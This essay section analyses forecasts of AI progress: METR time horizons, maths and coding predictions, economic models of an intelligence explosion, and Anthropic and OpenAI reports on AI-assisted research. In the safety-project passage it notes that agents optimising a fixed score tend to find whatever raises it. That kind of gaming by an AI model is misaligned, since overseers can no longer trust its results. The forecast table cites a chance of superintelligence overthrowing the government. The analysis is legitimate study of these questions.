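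People often take the number to mean how long an AI can work by itself, but it measures the difficulty of the task, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does an eight-hour horizon mean that AI can do any job for a day. METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, since they have clear instructions and a computer can check the result. (Ord has a separate objection to treating time horizons as a measure of intelligence.)

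The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and only 89 for those released since 2024. This is why some people say the horizon doubles every three months and others say four. The choice of tasks also matters, since the old set gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024. On the enlarged set, GPT-5's measured horizon was 55% longer, at 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

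Such differences grow quickly in a forecast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. If the best horizon had then doubled every 196 days, it would have reached 19 hours in November 2026. Doubling every 131 days would have brought it to 37 hours, and doubling every 89 days to 92 hours. The actual result was closest to the 37-hour forecast. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. The original seven-month trend was much further off, since it would have taken the horizon from one hour in February 2025 to only eight hours by November 2026.

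This comparison is rough because METR had to change its tasks again in between. The January set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Once models could do nearly all of the tasks, the set could barely distinguish a very strong model from a slightly stronger one. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That limit came from the tasks rather than the models, and it applies only to the January set.

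*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a working week therefore describes work whose results a computer can check. Developers can train models on such work more easily because they can reward correct results automatically.

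### Forecasts of mathematics

Forecasters have been too cautious about mathematics again and again. In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions, by the following June. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. (On another of his questions, about recognising images that someone had altered to fool the model, they expected slightly too much.)

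The same thing happened with the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In a tournament that year, AI experts put it at 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. This result counts heavily against the 2.3% forecast, though a single surprise doesn't prove that 8% was unreasonable.

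Progress since then has been much faster. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems. In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

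AI has been much better at proving things than at finding new things to prove. Patel quotes Ord's view that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. A prediction made in 2022 that AI would soon match mathematicians at everything they do would not yet have come true, even though AI has proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove.

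### Forecasts of coding

Several forecasts of AI coding in 2025 expected progress too soon. In March that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later argued that this had happened at Anthropic and that people had read too much into the remark, but he accepted that it was not yet true elsewhere. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, nonetheless judges the prediction clearly wrong.

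*AI 2027*, a scenario of a very fast takeoff published in April 2025, also overestimated the pace of progress. It predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that summer. In the LessWrong thread, Aaron Staley pointed out in August that the best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario was published. Coding agents had therefore made about half the predicted gain. Another reader noticed that the scenario's most aggressive curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, about ten times GPT-5's, and took this as strong evidence against the curve.

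The curve was wrong about 2025, but not by very long. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was more than seven times GPT-5's figure after only nine months, and a seven-month doubling time would have needed twenty. (METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the real increase may have been somewhat smaller.)

People who made forecasts in spring 2026 erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the medians as 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Mythos result nearly reached both medians before the survey closed. The median expert expected an 80%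 horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In November, models reached a horizon of a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and success rates fall with task length as they did for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is already a little over seven hours.

### Forecasts of research

The proximity claim depends on how much AI helps with AI research, and the evidence on that is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the difference. The estimate ranged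 from 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt's forecast was probably, but not certainly, too low. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Other forecasts of research look far too optimistic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares predicted time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate) with figures OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their own staff's real work. AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's measurements to the newest models gives time horizons 33 and 41 times longer, and *AI 2027*'s forecast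 was more than a hundred times too long. Naam also finds that the 80% time horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Some of this gap was foreseeable. An expert who knows a project can do a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. *AI 2027* had warned of such a difference. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. But even after a tenfold correction, agents' performance on real work trails the benchmark by a factor of three or four.

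How fast progress on this work looks also depends on the success rate people choose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives the length of task that agents complete half the time, which rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. The length they complete 80% of the time rose only from 13 minutes to 16. This calculation from four numbers is crude, but it fits Naam's finding. Agents became much more likely to manage hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones. People who want an assistant they don't have to check would notice little change, while someone who can run a hundred attempts and keep the best would notice a lot.

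These examples can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because people remember the forecasts that missed. But no simple correction would have fixed these errors. Anyone who learned from mathematics in 2022 to expect everything sooner would have expected too much of coding in 2025, and anyone who then became cautious would have expected too little in 2026. During 2025, many public forecasters moved their dates for AGI later, and during 2026 they moved them earlier.

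### How far forecasters disagree

In the most careful recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, in what year. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much as their labour.

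The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his view about a different milestone, superintelligence, on 13 November. Earlier in the year he had thought it was probably at least most of a decade away. AI's success in mathematics was the main reason he changed his mind. He argues that AI laboratories care about what works and not about theory for its own sake, so combining known ideas and trying them persistently, which AI does well, should be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics. METR's finding about the tests that models designed is a reason to doubt this, because research also involves deciding what to try.

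Two weeks later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland had just moved his forecast for an AI able to take over AI research forward by about three years. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that took place. Christiano, who once argued for a slow takeoff, now considers a very fast one a serious possibility, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

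| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts | April to May | Most of the panel agree that AGI, as defined above, exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Panel of superforecasters | April to May | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Patel | 13 November | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
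| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Lifland | November | AI that can take over AI research | Median 2027, previously about 2030 |
| Christiano | November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One chance in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Intelligence explosion giving AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
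| Erdil | 27 November | The same | 10 to 20% |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The expert panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would give AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2057. Even assuming arrival before 2100, the range was wide, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

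The panel and Patel differ partly because the survey closed six months before he wrote, and most of the mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic came out in between. They also differ partly because they used different milestones. AI could take over AI research while it was still poor at law or accounting, and a system could exist for some time before it was cheap enough to meet the panel's definition and before most of the panel agreed that it did.

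But different definitions can't explain the twenty-year gap between the forecasts unless the forecasters also disagree about the proximity claim. Someone could accept both Patel's date for automated AI research and the panel's date for AGI only if they thought that machines as good as the best AI researchers would need two more decades to learn everyone else's work. Patel expects those machines to make so much progress in a single year that they would learn the other work soon afterwards.

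Erdil has also changed his forecast, though by less. A chapter of his April 2025 episode with Patel was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", and Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) describes his forecast then as 2045 or later. His median for full automation is now 2040, which is at least five years sooner if both forecasts are for roughly the same thing. He and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's odds of an explosion were high enough to need a plan. They disagreed mainly over whether better AIs, working with a fixed stock of chips and data, could keep speeding up AI research until ten years of progress took about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is not yet good enough to give that a high probability.

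## 2021 to 2026: Estimating whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Erdil and Kokotajlo were in effect arguing over a premise missing from Good's argument, that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. In the 2020s researchers began trying to test this premise quantitatively, using a model that economists had built to study technological progress in general. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used versions of this model in a 2021 report on whether AI could raise world economic growth to 30% a year. He and others later applied them to AI research itself.

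### The standard model

Let *A* be the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third as much computing power as last year's to train a model of the same ability, *A* has tripled. Let *E* be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *E*^λ/*A*^β. More labour raises this rate, while better software lowers it because researchers have already used up the easier improvements. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

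For software to keep improving at a steady percentage rate, *E*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β. Software quality then doubles λ/β times each time research labour doubles. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. People can estimate it by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues made such comparisons in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of the eighteenfold figure for the rise in effort behind Moore's law. They found the same pattern in agriculture. The effort behind chips doubled about four times over 43 years, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so *r* for chips was about 5, far above 1 even though ideas were getting harder to find. Some of the money they counted as effort bought equipment, so the figure for labour alone would be lower.

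People designed the chips, and the number of designers did not rise with chip capacity, so chips did not set off an explosion. Full automation of AI research would remove that limit. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. If the gain makes each AI more capable instead, the proportionality is only an assumption. When *E* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, slows down if it is below 1, and continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1. In effect, *r* is a version of Yudkowsky's *k* that people can try to measure.

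Davidson's next model, in 2023, was an early attempt to cover the whole process. Davidson and Houlden explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) that it included research on hardware, rising spending on chips, and the period in which AI does only part of the research. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson examined for Forethought what would happen if only software improved. They argued that *r* could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had taken over the research. Davidson and Houlden then modelled how large the first speed-up would be and how far software could improve before it reached its limits. A reader of the LessWrong copy of their paper objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI laboratories, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence.

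### Estimates of r from the history of AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field. For software quality, they had only an average rate of improvement, which they assumed was constant. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, while the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

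A count of papers on language leaves out relevant work from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but computer vision researchers developed. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes *r* about 0.96. This measure leaves out everyone whose ideas OpenAI borrowed. If their effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true *r* is higher.

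The two measures therefore give answers on either side of 1, and the errors in each are large enough to account for the difference.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated how fast an intelligence explosion might go in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They started from the estimates based on papers and assumed that AI already did all the research.

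1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The growth rate is therefore proportional to *A*^0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17.

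Most of the acceleration would come late, and by the end of the 17 months, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The whole period would contain nine doublings, which would take 40 months at today's pace. If the formula still held after that, any number of further doublings would be over by month 19. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 at some point as software approaches physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

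The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If a day of expert research takes half a million tokens, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Even if *r* were below 1, such a large AI workforce could bring a large but temporary burst of progress.

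The λ estimate of 1.40 is suspicious. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because extra researchers get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call the value unrealistic and explain that they cannot reliably estimate λ and β separately from their data, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. The table repeats the calculation with the same *r*, 1.39, and smaller values of λ.

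| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement in software before progress is ten times faster | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | About 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | About 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 87% | About 130,000-fold | 32 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | About 15 million-fold | 44 months |

The result hardly changes if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5 the speed-up takes more than twice as long and requires an enormous improvement in software, which may not be possible. Someone who accepts the estimate of *r* can therefore still doubt the 17-month figure.

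### Computing power for experiments

The simple model counts only the thinking in research and leaves out the experiments AI researchers have to run, which use a lot of computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. Enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing only if the elasticity is above 1. If it is zero, extra labour is useless without more computing. A company that can easily use one in place of the other will buy much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheap compared with wages. Whitfill and Wu looked for this pattern at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and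 2024.

Their first estimate was 2.58, so an *r* above 1 would be enough for an explosion. They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the newest models, which would mean research needs more computing as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, an explosion could happen only if progress would also accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible.

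The data cannot show which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong proportion would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but a change over time could badly distort the second estimate.

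One reply is that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This helps only if researchers can learn what they need from such models. If they use the new efficiency to build a stronger model and then need to experiment on models nearly as strong, they can run no more experiments than before. The dispute is therefore about how well small experiments predict large ones. Scaling laws show that some results carry over very well, but an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one.

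Software progress might also speed up greatly despite a shortage of computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a version of the economists' formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. In that version, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster, so a year of progress would take about twelve days. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and computing have equal weight, which reproduces the figure of 30, an elasticity of 0.67 lowers the ceiling to four times today's pace, and 0.5 lowers it to twice.

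Ho and Whitfill also considered an elasticity of exactly 1, at which there is no ceiling. Adding only labour is still less effective than adding labour and computing together, so *r* would have to exceed about 3 rather than 1. None of their estimates is that high. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much they can achieve with less computing, which would be better evidence than the spending records of four companies.

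### Gains that depend on scale

Past improvements in software may have depended on the growth of computing in a different way. According to a widely used estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more computing the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the total was still less than a hundredfold after they added others from published work.

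Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extending the curves to 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and the better balance between model size and training text that DeepMind used for Chinchilla made up 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters.

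If they are right, estimates of *r* from this period are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because some of the gains that people attribute to research came from having more computing power to use it on. Automated researchers with the same chips every year could not make those gains, however capable they were.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have discovered methods suited to ever larger computers because they expected to have them. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that use those chips better, as university researchers already do. Nobody has yet measured how productive such a search would be at a leading company.

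### Tasks that resist automation

Some parts of AI research may remain too difficult for AI long after it can do the rest. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks weak links, because the slowest necessary task holds back the whole process. The slowdown is smaller if people can move to the tasks that AI can't do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a model in which an explosion doesn't require full automation, as long as the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. Using Tadepalli's estimate of how much the tasks depend on one another, unlimited AI labour could raise research output at most sixfold when AI can do half the tasks. The limit rises to about 370-fold when AI can do 90% of them and 130,000-fold at 99%.

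An explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI has to learn new research tasks, or the work left to people will slow research down. It also has to need less computing power for tasks it can already do, or the fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly. Each kind has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for new tasks (interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happened in 49% of the simulations. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

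That 49% is probably too high as an overall probability, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. The estimate for new tasks also depends on METR's time horizons, and AI may be slower to learn research tasks that require judgment.

METR found signs of a weak link between AGI and the singularity in July 2026, when it let AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 per 1% increase in speed. AI might therefore produce a spurt of progress that soon stalls.

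Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) are more optimistic about weak links. In their model, which covers both software and hardware, fast enough automation of research on both could in principle cause an explosion despite the weak links. Chan and colleagues, who cite this result, add that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will matter.

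### Data and long training runs

AI also needs data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and see whether the result improves. It suits biology much less, because the experiments are slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

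Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI might become drastically better at programming, mathematics and designing training methods while improving only slowly in medicine or management for lack of data. Such an explosion would not necessarily produce AGI, though it might if AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

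The last bottleneck is time. A leading model can take three months or more to train. In the 17-month calculation, software quality doubles in less than three months from the third doubling onwards, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If no doubling could take less than three months, nine of them would need 29 months, and progress would never become more than one and a half times as fast as it is now. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a finished model repeatedly instead of training a new one, and efficient methods shorten the training itself. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. (Ord's work on generation time deals with this limit in more detail.)

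### From coder to superintelligence in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors forecast much faster progress in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do all the programming of a company's best engineer, faster and at a low cost. They estimated how long people would take to get from there to the next stage without AI's help, and divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

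The next stage is an AI that can do all of AI research. People alone might need about five years to build it, according to a sympathetic reader who summarised the argument on Interconnects, an AI newsletter. In the scenario, the superhuman coder makes progress five times as fast and the superhuman researcher 25 times as fast. If the speed-up rises smoothly from 5 to 25, the five years of work take six months. Later stages raise the speed-up to 250 and then 2,000, so about two decades of unaided human work and then about a century more take a few months altogether, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

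The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are mostly judgment. Nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher, so both the number of years people would need to improve on one and the speed-up it would bring are guesses. A tenfold error in either would change a takeoff of months into one of years.

The best-known criticism concerned the date of the superhuman coder. In June 2025 the blogger titotal pointed out that one of the scenario's curves made each doubling of AI's time horizon take 10% less time than the last. Such a curve becomes infinite within ten times the length of the first doubling, however weak the AI is at the start. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes the more general objection that AI is getting better at many things at once instead of becoming superhuman at a few. On this view, AI will be far better than people at completing a programming task, but most of the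 constraints on building software will remain.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its models with a version that treats programming and "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, as separate abilities. Tadepalli lists it among the models that use the standard growth equation. Its forecast date for the full automation of coding was about three years later than before, mainly because Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected less help from AI before that point. Lifland largely undid this change in November 2026, when he brought his forecast forward by about three years. The forecasters have revised their dates a great deal in both directions, with little new evidence about what would happen after the research was automated.

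### How near the threshold is

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, with people still doing part of the work. They multiplied three quantities:

*r* × (growth in research effort per point of AI ability) × (points of ability gained from better software)

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Across past models, multiplying training computing by about 2.7 added 6.5 points, and they assumed that an equal gain in software efficiency would add as much. They set *r* at 1 because software quality and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. To reach the threshold, each further point must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one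 point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and reaching 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, and making engineers faster does not speed up research as a whole by the same amount.

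But 9% is an average, and Chan and colleagues believe the effect of each point has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19%, well above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold and also came from the last eight points, the gain per point would be the same 9%. They judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

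Forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform people on month-long research projects.

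The threshold also depends on *r*, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 for lack of better data. If *r* is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, each point would have to add only 8% to research effort, and AI would already have passed the threshold. If *r* is 0.96, the value implied by OpenAI's staff and computing, each point would have to add 16%.

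## 2026: What AI companies report about AI building AI

How close AI research is to the threshold depends on how much AI already helps with it. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both published figures about their own research in 2026. Some figures describe AI assistance, where AI does part of the work and people direct it. Others relate to full automation, where AI would do everything, including deciding what to work on. Very few measure acceleration, where models improve faster than before. Even a lot of assistance may bring little acceleration if it goes to tasks that were not holding research back, and acceleration can also have other causes, such as hiring more people.

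### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June. The company was then preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026), so it had a commercial reason to make its model Claude look capable. It still included several caveats that weaken its figures.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This doesn't by itself show that anyone saved time, because an engineer might spend as long explaining a task and checking the result as writing the code would have taken. The amount of code added is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their value.

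In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than they would have without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues used. This restriction matters because people also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic was unlikely to pay someone to spend that long on it.

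Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such gains. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own, larger survey. For example, someone who finishes a chart in a tenth of the time gains little value if the chart doesn't change anyone's mind.

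Anthropic also gives every new model the same test, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic warns against expecting anything similar in real training. In METR's NanoGPT trial, agents soon ran out of easy improvements while people kept finding more. But because the test stays the same, the results show that Claude became far better at pursuing goals that are set by someone else and can be scored by a computer.

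### A safety project run by agents

In April, Anthropic described a research project in which Claude agents designed every experiment themselves. The project was about whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model without holding it back, a problem people will face if they have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Researchers can study this by having a weaker AI model, which makes mistakes, supervise a stronger one and measuring how much of its potential the stronger model still reaches.

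The score is 0% if the stronger model does no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between these two levels in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the supervisor got 60% of questions right and the stronger model could get 80%, the humans' result would bring the stronger model to just under 65%, and the agents' result would bring it to over 79%.

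The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. They ran for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people worked, and used about $18,000 of computing. That is cheap for research, and a company could pay for hundreds of such projects.

However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is a serious limitation for a safety method, which is meant to work on the strongest models. Agents trying hundreds of ideas against a fixed score will tend to find whatever raises the score, and some of what they find will depend on peculiarities of the small models. To automate this research fully, AI would also have to choose a problem worth solving and notice when the score no longer measured progress on it.

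### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgment too. It searched real research sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and found 129. It showed Claude models the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

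These percentages would mean little by themselves, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly. It therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the researcher's next move were strong in nine moments out of ten, a model with both of these success rates would beat the researcher about 24% of the time. Such a model would be a poor replacement for the researcher, but it could still be a useful adviser if the researcher could tell which of its suggestions to take.

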